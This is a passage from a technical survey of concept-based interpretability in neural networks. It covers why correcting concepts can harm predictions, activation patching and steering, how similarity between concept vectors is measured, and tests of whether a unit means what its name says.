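Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because they describe the representation but not how the label predictor uses it. Four months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proved that there is no upper limit to the harm corrections can do, even when the conditions nearly hold.

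The proof uses a small artificial task with one known concept, C, and one missing factor, U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is Y = C + wU, where w is a number greater than 1. The model's prediction of the concept, Ĉ, is wrong with probability p. Instead of storing U directly, the residual stores Z = Ĉ XOR U, which is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they are equal. The label predictor recovers U by comparing the concept with the residual:

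f(c, z) = c + w × (c XOR z)

Suppose w = 10 and C and U are both 1, so the correct answer is 11. The model wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, which makes Z = 1.

- Before the correction: 0 + 10 × (0 XOR 1) = 10, which is off by 1
- After the correction: 1 + 10 × (1 XOR 1) = 1, which is off by 10

The residual made sense only in combination with the wrong concept value, so when someone corrects the concept and leaves the residual unchanged, the label predictor gets U wrong. The average squared error rises from p to w²p. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and the shortfall in sufficiency approaches zero as p becomes small. But for any p, however small, a large enough w makes the added error arbitrarily large.

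A larger w increases the added error, but it also spreads out the correct answers, which makes the error less serious. The variance of the correct answers is (1 + w²)/4, and the added error, (w² − 1)p, is less than 4p times that variance. If the model gets the concept wrong 1% of the time, the added error is less than 4% of the variance. Training with L_int would also discourage this code, since there is only one concept to correct. Still, the example proves that nearly meeting both conditions doesn't make a correction safe.

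### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int covers only the case where someone corrects every concept. With dozens or hundreds of concepts, people are more likely to correct a few, and this can cause harm even without leakage. Suppose a model calculates the score 2a − 2b from two concepts and predicts class A if the score exceeds 1 and class B otherwise. The true values are a = 1 and b = 1, but the model guesses 0 for both. The guesses and the true values both give a score of 0, and so class B, but correcting only a raises the score to 2 and changes the prediction to class A.

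| Concept values (a, b) | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model's guess: (0, 0) | 0 | B, which is right |
| Only a corrected: (1, 0) | 2 | A, which is wrong |
| Both corrected: (1, 1) | 0 | B, which is right |

The model's two errors cancelled each other out, so correcting only one produced a wrong answer. Changing the label predictor can't fix this without causing errors elsewhere, because f receives the same input for the half-corrected object as for an object whose true values are (1, 0), which does belong to class A. The dips that Galliamov and colleagues found therefore don't by themselves prove leakage.

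Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as η(S) = R_S − R_∅, where R_S is the average task error after the corrections and R_∅ is the average error before them. They first measured it on artificial data with 5 known concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones. With so few known concepts, they could test all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders of correcting them. When the model had no special training, 84% of the orders included a harmful stage. The share was larger when the hidden concepts mattered more for the task.

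They then used the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 attributes and tested 512 random orders for each model. After ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes increased the average error measure by 0.0198. With L_int added, correcting them decreased it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still had at least one harmful stage.

Their remedy is another training term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

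L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

During training, the computer picks a random set of concepts to treat as already corrected, then one more to correct. The penalty adjusts only the residual and the label predictor, so the model can't reduce it by distorting its concept predictions. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average largest increase in error along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

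The drop in the size of the harm is probably the more useful result, because a stage counts as harmful even if the error increases by a tiny amount. These figures are averages over all the test photographs, so the result for a single photograph can be much worse. The concepts were also corrected in random order, whereas people would choose which ones to correct. Verghese and colleagues note that random orders may produce combinations that no real bird has.

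Another approach is to update the residual whenever someone corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model that estimates how its concepts and residual units vary together for each image. For one concept and one residual unit, the update is:

change in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in concept

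If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's internal score by 2 raises the residual unit by 1. With 22 bird attributes, this model was 68.2% accurate before corrections, compared with 47.9% for a strict bottleneck. With all 22 attributes corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, higher than the 84.9% of a simple classifier given only the true attributes.

Marcou and colleagues still needed L_int. When they enlarged the residual from 20 units to 500 and trained without L_int, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy. The model predicted the concepts about as well as before, but it evidently had another way to get from the image to the answer.

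### Perfect, expert and automatic correctors

It is hard to tell why a correction fails on a real dataset, because the labels may be wrong and nobody knows which concepts are missing. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of fictional robots. A known rule classifies each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent" by features of its body, such as the shape of its feet and whether it has knees.

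The study compared several sets of concepts. The "rule" set contained the seven concepts that the labelling rule uses. The "discovered" set contained the concepts people might list after seeing a sample with only six of the ten kinds of feet. In other sets, a computer chose or labelled the concepts.

There were also three correctors: a perfect one that used the dataset's own labels, a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that answered based on the picture. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers. It gives each model's accuracy after all the concepts that model was uncertain about were corrected.

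| Concept set | Model | No corrections | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Standard | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Rule | Embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Discovered | Standard | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Discovered | Embedding | 85.8% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Chosen by a language model | Standard | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Chosen by a language model | Embedding | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

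An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. The standard model did better only with the rule's own concepts and a perfect corrector. The discovered concepts left out some kinds of feet, and no correction could add them. Even with every concept corrected, the standard model was right on 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the others.

The language model was a poor corrector, although it was also right about 80% of the time on the rule and discovered sets. On average across those sets, the expert's corrections improved the standard model 42% as much as perfect corrections did, while the language model's improved it only 11% as much. The language model's mistakes were mostly about knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure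 of how useful a corrector is.

On the sets that a computer had chosen or labelled, even perfect corrections usually made models less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, for example 0.8 with 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though this corrected no errors. They conclude that the models had relied on leaked information in the exact scores. Part of the drop could also come from giving the label predictor values unlike those it was trained on, as in the x-ray experiments.

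The embedding model's accuracy hardly changed on these sets, whoever made the corrections. This is probably because the model was so rarely uncertain that the procedure corrected concepts on only about 5% of the robots, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores its concepts. With the rule's concepts, perfect corrections improved its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Corrections can also fail because the model represents both answers in almost the same way. Another model in the benchmark learns two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". For a concept it couldn't detect, the two lists were nearly identical, so changing the answer had little effect.

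A rule about weights that seems reasonable can have a similar result. The standard model couldn't detect knees. A developer might require that knees never count against a class, and in this case that rule set their weight to zero. The rule made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept then improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

The benchmark also tests whether a model can save people work. The model checks completed Sudoku grids, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and passes grids it is unsure about to a person. It has to be 99% accurate on the grids it decides itself. An ordinary network could decide only 2.6% of clearly printed grids, while the standard concept model decided 79.8%.

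The share rose to 84.0% if a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain grid, and to 88.5% if they checked all 27. But the extra checking took more work than it saved. After subtracting the work spent on checking, the model saved 81.9% of the work with up to three checks and 74.5% with all 27, though these figures varied a lot between training runs.

### Changing a direction inside a larger network

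Most networks have no list of concept values to overwrite. Researchers can instead change the activations along a concept vector, but the output may then change for a misleading reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a technique called activation patching. A researcher runs the network on input A, records its activations, and copies part of them into a run on input B. To copy only what lies along a direction v of length 1, they calculate:

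new activations = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Here h_A and h_B are the two sets of activations, and v·h is the position of h along v. A network with three middle units shows what can go wrong. For an input x, the units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

Suppose that a researcher patches from input 3 into input 1, where the units are normally (1, 0, 1):

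- Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 3), and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.
- Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 3, but only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The diagonal patch works by converting the first unit's difference between the two inputs into a change in the second unit, which is normally inactive.

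Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Earlier research had found that the model partly relies on which name came first. Makelov and colleagues searched one layer for a direction that seemed to carry this information. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference.

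They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. If the direction carried the information, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. They also tested a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Patching this direction changed the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. After the same kind of removal, the effect was still 127.5%.

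The distinction between a real route and an unused one is not always clear. Makelov and colleagues point out that in the three-unit network, rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal look like the real route. The suspicious layer could also be described as containing two signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely in real models, because nearly every layer between two communicating parts would then need such a pair.

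### How well steering works

Researchers also add concept vectors to a language model's activations to steer what it writes. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a common way to make such a vector. The method combines each of 5 pairs of prompts with 100 questions. One prompt in each pair expresses the concept and the other does not. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two prompts across the 500 combinations.

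How well steering works varies widely between concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that steering tends to work better when the activations with and without the concept are clearly separated. Steering can also fail because of the method rather than the model. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed which words and layers they used to extract the vectors. Failing to steer a model with a vector is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

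AxBench, a test from 2025, used 500 concepts to compare steering with prompting and further training. Each reply is rated from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept, whether it answers the question and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. The test didn't measure side effects on other abilities.

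In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They also measured knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and safety. No method that changed activations made the models express concepts more strongly than the best prompts did without causing more side effects overall, although some had beaten prompting on earlier tests. Stronger steering usually increased both the concept's presence and the side effects. When the questions were in other languages, the concept often still appeared, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant.

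Despite these results, steering is still useful because a person can adjust its strength continuously and sometimes push a concept further than a prompt can. But it is an imprecise way to test what happens when a concept changes. If a vector for one concept also changes the model's fluency and arithmetic, it is hard to tell which changes in the output are due to the concept.

### What a changed output establishes

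If changing a representation changes the model's output, the output depends on that representation, at least for the values tried. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the model may get the same information another way, as with the residual of 500 units, or the old and new values may be nearly the same inside the model.

An intervention can't establish what the representation means. If the toy unit labeled "hooked beak" really responded to branches, setting it to 0 would still change the prediction from parrot to duck.

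In a strict bottleneck, once someone has replaced every concept value with the label people gave to the image, the image no longer affects the prediction. High accuracy at that point shows that the label predictor can use these labels, not that the model can find the concepts in an image. Espinosa Zarlenga even trained a network that improved with corrections although nobody had trained its units to match the concepts. It had learned to use the supplied values through L_int alone.

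Changing a concept in a model cannot show what causes what in the world. To learn whether treating a swollen knee would slow the arthritis, for example, a doctor needs evidence from patients.

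## Which concepts are similar?

The answer to a similarity question is usually a ranked list: the nearest concept, the next nearest and so on. But "similar" can mean at least four things, and they can produce quite different lists. Someone who asks a bird model which concepts are like "hooked beak" might mean concepts that are:

- close in the model's space, because the numbers that represent them are nearly the same
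- active on the same examples, such as "green feathers" in a collection where most birds with hooked beaks are parrots
- described in similar words, such as "straight beak", although no bird has both
- used for the same purpose, such as a unit for branches that also raises the parrot score

People usually answer with the first kind because it is the easiest to calculate. They then tend to interpret it as one of the other three.

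### Distance and angle

Two formulas are common. For vectors a and b with k numbers each:

- Euclidean (straight-line) distance: d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_k − b_k)²)
- Cosine similarity: cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_k b_k) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| is the length of a, √(a₁² + … + a_k²)

A distance of 0 means the vectors are identical. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Cosine ignores length, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 even though the distance between them is 2.

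A plain concept bottleneck model has only one number per concept for each image, so it has no concept vectors to compare. A person can instead compare the concepts' weights to see whether the model uses them for similar purposes. In the toy bird model, the weights for parrot and duck are (3, −2) for "hooked beak", (1, 1) for "green feathers" and (−2, 3) for "webbed feet". "Hooked beak" has a cosine of 0.20 with "green feathers" and −0.92 with "webbed feet", because hooked beaks and webbed feet change the parrot and duck scores in nearly opposite directions.

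Cosine also depends on where zero is. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Researchers often subtract the average of all the concepts because a large shared component can make them all look similar. The similarity of two concepts then depends partly on which others are in the set.

### Why closeness can be arbitrary

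A more serious problem is that two models can make identical predictions but differ in which concepts they place close together. Suppose a model represents two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a later part of the model scores each vector as w₁ × first number + w₂ × second number.

- As they stand, the vectors have a cosine of (1 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (√2 × √2) = 0.
- If someone multiplies every first number by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8.

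If the same person divides w₁ by 3, two concepts that were unrelated become very similar, even though every score and prediction stays the same.

Straight-line distance has the same weakness. Before the stretch, a third concept at (0, 1) is the nearest neighbour of (1, 1), at a distance of 1 compared with 2 for (1, −1). After the stretch, the third concept is at a distance of 3 and the other is still at 2, so the other is now the nearest neighbour.

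Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when training leaves this freedom. They studied linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model has a vector for each user and each item, and multiplies the two to predict the user's interest. X is the table of which users chose which items, the rows of XA are the user vectors, the rows of B are the item vectors, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large numbers. Two training objectives are common:

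- Penalise the product: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Penalise each part separately: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Stretching a column of B and shrinking the matching column of A by the same factor leaves ABᵀ unchanged. The resulting solutions are all equally good under the first objective, so the cosine similarities between items are arbitrary. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0.

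The second objective removes this freedom because stretching now increases the penalty. In the toy example, let w₁ be √2 and s be the stretch. The first coordinates and their weight then add 2s² + 2/s² to the penalty. This is smallest at s = 1, where it equals 4, compared with about 18.2 at s = 3, so training settles on s = 1. The vectors can still rotate together, but that doesn't change the distances or angles between them.

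A unique answer may not be meaningful, because the penalty favours small numbers and there is no obvious reason why the smallest numbers should match people's sense of similarity. Steck and colleagues leave this question open. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known groups, the pattern of cosines varied greatly between reasonable stretches, and the second objective produced another pattern.

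The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because training these networks combines several penalties that can affect each layer differently. To avoid the problem, they suggest training the model on cosine similarity, or comparing items by the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors.

### Relations that a model should know

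People can test a model's distances between concepts by checking them against known relations. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) used pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. Among the ten digit concepts and ten colour concepts, the nearest concept to each digit should have been its colour, and vice versa.

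Concept vectors, found with a classifier as in the "stripes" example, matched all 20 concepts to their partners. So did vectors that an algorithm learned based on which concepts occur together. Concept embedding models matched only 87% on average, with a spread of 19 percentage points.

The perfect scores are easier to get than they look. If every 2 is red and everything red is a 2, the two classifiers train on the same images with the same labels, so they should find nearly the same direction. It is also debatable whether the digit and the colour should be close, since they always appear together but are different concepts. A model that kept them apart might represent them better.

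Raman and colleagues then tested how stable the neighbours were. They listed each concept's three nearest neighbours and calculated what share of the list stayed the same when they retrained the model or added a little noise to the data. On the bird photographs and on a set of simple computer-drawn shapes, the lists from concept embeddings and concept vectors changed a lot. Some of this change may come from the freedom that Steck and colleagues describe, since two training runs can produce versions of the same solution that are stretched differently.

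The standard of comparison was a "label vector", a list of 0s and 1s recording which training images have the concept. This assumes that similar concepts often occur together, and the result also depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose that two rare concepts each appear in 10 of 1,000 photographs, never together. Their label vectors differ in 20 places, so the straight-line distance between them is √20 ≈ 4.5. Two common concepts that appear in 300 photographs each, 200 of them shared, have label vectors that differ in 200 places, so their distance is √200 ≈ 14.1. The rare pair is closer by this measure, but its cosine similarity is 0, compared with 0.67 for the common pair.

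Knowing which concepts are related can make an expert's corrections more useful. If an expert confirms that a bird's wing and body are grey but doesn't mention the tail, the tail is probably grey too. Raman and colleagues fill in each missing concept with the average value of the nearest concepts that the expert has supplied. On the bird photographs, this improved accuracy when they measured nearness with label vectors and the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. When they measured nearness with the models' own vectors, it reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

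Knowing what occurs together helps on this task, and label vectors record exactly that. The experiment therefore shows that a model's distances can be a poor measure of co-occurrence, but they might still reflect some other kind of similarity.

### Active on the same examples

Researchers can also measure co-occurrence from a model's activations instead of people's labels, which lets them compare concepts from two networks whose vectors can't be compared directly. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) show both networks the same image patches, then try to predict how strongly a concept from the first network is present in each patch using only the second network's activations. The concept's similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Multiplying all of a concept's values by 3 doesn't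 change the correlation, so this measure avoids the simplest form of the stretching problem.

The strongest examples are misleading here too, because two concepts can share their top images and be uncorrelated on all the others. This happens partly because the prediction method concentrates on getting the largest values right. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore show people the patches where the prediction was much too high or much too low. To test whether a difference matters, they replace the first network's real strengths with the predicted ones and check whether its classifications change.

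### Similar meaning, different function

Researchers can compare concepts by meaning using a second model that was trained to relate images and words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this. SemanticLens collects the images that most strongly activate a unit (30 were enough on ImageNet) and crops them to the relevant part. The second model turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit. The cosine between two units' averages measures how similar their examples are in the second model's representation.

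In studies with more than 200 crowd workers, the tool's measures of similarity and clarity agreed fairly well with people's judgements, with correlations above 0.74. When participants picked the odd one out of three concepts, the similarity measure often did better than they did, though Dreyer and colleagues suspect that some participants were rushing.

The tool can also measure redundancy, which is the average similarity between each unit and its closest match. Dreyer and colleagues warn that units with the same meaning may still have different functions. In their example, which they did not test, the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them in opposite ways.

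Concepts that have little in common can also affect a model's output in the same way. One image classifier used units for palm trees and carts to recognise an ox. Palm trees and carts both appear in photographs of oxen, and detecting either one made the classifier more likely to answer "ox".

With sparse autoencoders, we can compare the two kinds of similarity directly. Each feature has a direction, which is what it adds to the model's activations, and usually a written description of what activates it. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) lists the neighbours of six features from a small version of Gemma 2, both by direction and by description. The table shows three of these features.

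| Feature | Neighbours by direction | Neighbours by description |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Robert" | Smoking and health; another "Robert" feature; the word "once" | The same other "Robert" feature; two features for particular people or names |
| Quality, reliability or suitability | Approval; improvement; "best" or "optimal" | Quality control; suitability; choosing products |
| Conditional language and uncertainty | Medical procedures; invitations to take part; disappointment | Three more features for conditional language or uncertainty |

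Some of the neighbours by direction make sense and others seem unrelated, but they resembled the original features in how much of the preceding text influenced them. Lin and colleagues measure this in bits. Zero bits means a single word has all the influence, and each further bit doubles the number of equally influential words. The "quality" feature scored 1.5 bits, or about three words. Its neighbours by direction scored 1.4 to 1.6 bits, while its neighbours by description scored 3.9 to 4.5, or roughly 15 to 23 words.

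Lin and colleagues suggest that the two lists differ because one feature "about beauty" might respond to the word itself and another to a description of a beautiful scene, which takes much more text to recognise. The lists also differ because a feature's direction concerns what it does, while its description concerns what activates it. Arad and colleagues found the same gap with their input and output scores. Six features are too few to show how often the lists disagree. Every feature has a nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour is far away, which may be why "Robert" appeared next to smoking.

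### Families of concepts in language models

Concept vectors in language models usually look much more orderly. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, and the vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sides' stories.

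The closest vector to "warmth versus coldness" in Qwen3-8B was "empathy versus indifference", with a cosine of 0.943. "Care versus harm" was also close at 0.850, while the median for all the other concepts was 0.163. The researchers grouped the vectors from this model into families and then measured how similar the members of each family were in two other models.

| Family | Average cosine in Qwen3-8B | In Llama-3.1-8B | In Gemma 2 9B |
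|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Honesty and owning up | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random groups of the same size averaged about 0.07. Similarities for individual concepts were also consistent across models. For each concept, the researchers ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity, and the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.987. These rankings are far more stable than the neighbours Raman and colleagues found, probably in part because each vector averages over thousands of stories.

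These cosines can be misleading for opposites. The vector for coldness is constructed by reversing the sign of the vector for warmth, so their cosine is −1. By this measure, warmth is less similar to coldness than to an unrelated concept, though many people would call the two opposites closely related.

The three models may also agree partly because they were given the same stories. Word counts alone could distinguish the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore took ten pairs and replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones such as "thing" or "place". Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. So the vectors don't depend on a few distinctive words, but they could still depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

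*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated, on Gemma 2 27B, an Anthropic study of 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both models, the main direction of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the emotions formed similar families. However, about a third of the emotions changed family when the clustering started from a different random seed, so the boundaries between families mean little. Much of the pattern was already present in Gemma's fixed vectors for single words and word parts, before any layer had taken the context into account.

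Hollowell also found that emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same words of new texts, with a correlation of 0.907. This is partly expected because an emotion's activation is calculated from its vector, so a text that scores high on one vector will usually score high on another that points nearly the same way.

### "Is a kind of" has a direction

Distance and cosine can't show which of two concepts includes the other, as rectangle includes square, because both give the same number whichever concept comes first. Concept vectors could still contain this information, but finding it would require a different measure. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, looked for it in mathematics, where definitions determine which concept includes which.

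Gangloff's measure is a ratio, r(a → b). It takes the average score of texts about a on b's vector and divides it by the average score of texts about b on the same vector. In a toy case where the average text about a concept matches the concept's vector, this is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / |b|². Let "rectangle" be (1, 0) and "square" be (1, 1), so that a square has everything a rectangle has and something more:

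- r(square → rectangle) = 1 / 1 = 1, because a text about squares is fully about rectangles too
- r(rectangle → square) = 1 / 2 = 0.5, because a text about rectangles is only partly about squares

The cosine is 0.71 in both orders. The ratio does record the direction, at least when the vectors have this form.

For real concept vectors, the ratio didn't reliably show which of two structures includes the other. Gangloff calculated vectors in four open models for 97 mathematical structures, using up to 90 texts per structure that language models wrote and screened. In 520 pairs, one structure includes the other. The ratio was higher in the correct direction for only 54% to 59% of these pairs, which is not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. It did fall as concepts became less closely related. In one model, it averaged 0.42 for structures three steps apart in the web of definitions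 and 0.26 for those five steps apart. But at equal distances, texts scored no higher on a structure that included their own than on an unrelated one.

Simple word statistics captured closeness at least as well. Gangloff represented each text by how often it used certain words and pairs of words, and built concept vectors from those numbers alone. A random text about a concept scored higher on that concept's vector than a random other text 98% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for vectors built from the language models' activations. The comparison favours word counts somewhat, because 38% of the texts named their concept. But when Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that word statistics could predict, what remained no longer reflected closeness.

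The models contained more information than their concept vectors did. Gangloff trained a classifier on the activations for statements such as "x is an abelian group". The hardest false statements were near misses, where x was a group but not an abelian one. In the larger of the two models tested, the classifier ranked a true statement above a near miss about 98% of the time, even for structures absent from its training data.

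A different kind of vector recovered some of this. It was computed from questions of the form "Is x a c?" by taking the activations at the name of the object and subtracting the average for objects that were not examples of c. On new questions, these vectors ranked real examples above other objects 82% to 89% of the time, whereas the ordinary concept vectors were at chance. So if "is a kind of" is missing from a map of concept vectors, the reason may be how the vectors were made. Gangloff points out that concepts without exact definitions, such as emotions, could have similar gaps that nobody would notice.

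### Using similarity to find faults

Closeness is most useful for deciding which concepts to examine further. Close concepts may be duplicates, a common fault seen in the two purple concepts in the Neural Concept Binder. A short distance shows duplication only if it is small compared with the uncertainty in the vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this uncertainty by making each concept's vector twice, from separate halves of the stories. The two versions were typically about 6 degrees apart, while warmth and empathy were about 19 degrees apart. By this test, none of the 1,036 concepts duplicated another.

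The opposite fault is a single concept that mixes two ideas, like the slot that held both circles and pentagons in the Concept Swapping Network. SemanticLens looks for such mixtures by splitting a unit's examples into two clusters and measuring how different their averages are. Neighbours that change with every training run can be a sign of a poor encoding. So can pairs of concepts that are encoded close together but are unlike each other, which Neural Concept Binder looks for.

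Closeness is a weaker guide to which properties two concepts share. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) studied a popular method that trains a program to predict properties people have listed for a word, such as "is a bird" for "raven", from the word's vector in BERT. Success is supposed to show that the vector contains the property. But the method could also predict nonsensical and even random properties to some extent. The paper concludes that the method mainly detects which words have vectors near each other.

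Closeness also doesn't show that one concept can replace another. Suppose a model decides between a zebra and a boarfish with the score 3 × zebra stripes − 3 × boarfish stripes. A zebra scores 3 and a boarfish scores −3. If a person merges the two concepts because their examples look alike, both animals activate the merged concept equally and get the same score, whatever weight that concept has. GPT-4's advice to merge concepts in the Sudoku experiment may have caused this kind of damage.

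## Does the concept mean what its name says?

Suppose that a person has put all four questions to a unit named "grey", and every answer looks right. They might reason like this:

1. The unit's examples are all grey.
2. The objects it excludes are all other colours.
3. Overwriting the unit changes the prediction in the way that a change of colour should.
4. Its nearest neighbours are concepts that one would expect to find near grey.
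5. A unit with these four properties means what the person means by "grey".
6. Therefore, the model has the person's concept of grey.

The first four statements can be true even if the fifth, the conclusion, is false, because the first four describe only objects that the person has looked at. A concept also covers objects that nobody has shown the model yet, and the conclusion is true only if the unit will treat those objects as the person would.

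### A "grey" unit that detects size

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of single objects, of which 100 show a large grey stone and 900 show a small piece of red, blue or green fruit. The unit named "grey" returns 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones, whatever their colour. On this collection, it detects grey with 100% precision and 100% recall. The label predictor uses the unit to tell stones from fruit.

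The last column of the table shows what changes when someone adds a pebble, which is grey but small. The similarity row compares concepts by the examples that activate them.

| Question | Answer from the original collection | Answer with the pebble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the examples are grey, and no grey object is missing | The pebble is missing from the examples |
| Contrastive: why grey and not red? | Large grey objects next to small red ones, which differ in both colour and size | A large stone counts as grey and the pebble doesn't, although only their size differs |
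| Intervention | Changing "grey" from 1 to 0 turns "stone" into "fruit" | The model calls the pebble a fruit until someone changes "grey" from 0 to 1 |
| Similarity | "Large" is active on exactly the same examples | "Large" still is, whereas a unit that detected grey would now differ from it |

Each of the four answers exposes the mistake, but only when the pebble is included. Without it, the similarity answer still gives a hint, because it shows that "grey" and "large" always go together. Someone who notices this knows to look for an object that is grey or large but not both, but can't tell which of the two units is wrong. A large red object would expose the mistake as well as a pebble does.

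If the collection has no such object, the person can search another one, since a unit's apparent meaning may depend on the images used to probe it. They can also make one by shrinking a stone in an image editor. A model's own decoder is less reliable for this. If the person changes the value of the concept named "grey" and the decoder draws a smaller grey stone, the name is clearly wrong. But a decoder that has seen only large grey objects and small colourful ones may change size and colour together, so the person still can't tell which one the concept represents.

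Neural Concept Binder builds a similar coincidence into its test with grey cubes, but there the error was in the classifier rather than the concept.

### Looking in the wrong place

Many concepts belong to a particular part of a picture, so people can also check whether a unit responds to that part. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with methods that estimate how much each pixel contributes to a unit's value. In bird photographs for which the model had predicted the concept correctly, the important pixels for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The paper warns that these methods may not suit concept bottleneck models, so their results alone are fairly weak evidence.

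Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the pictures instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the concept's value. They used three tests:

- Adversarial changes: a program searches for the change outside the region that shifts the concept's value the most. The resulting picture may look like nothing in the data.
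- Natural changes: the researchers compare real images in which the concept has the same true value, and record the largest difference between the model's values.
- Masking: they black out the concept's own region, then the region of an unrelated concept. Only the first should matter much.

They began with simple drawings in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so there were no correlations for the models to learn. Every model identified all the shapes correctly. But adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture shifted a concept's value by an average of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models.

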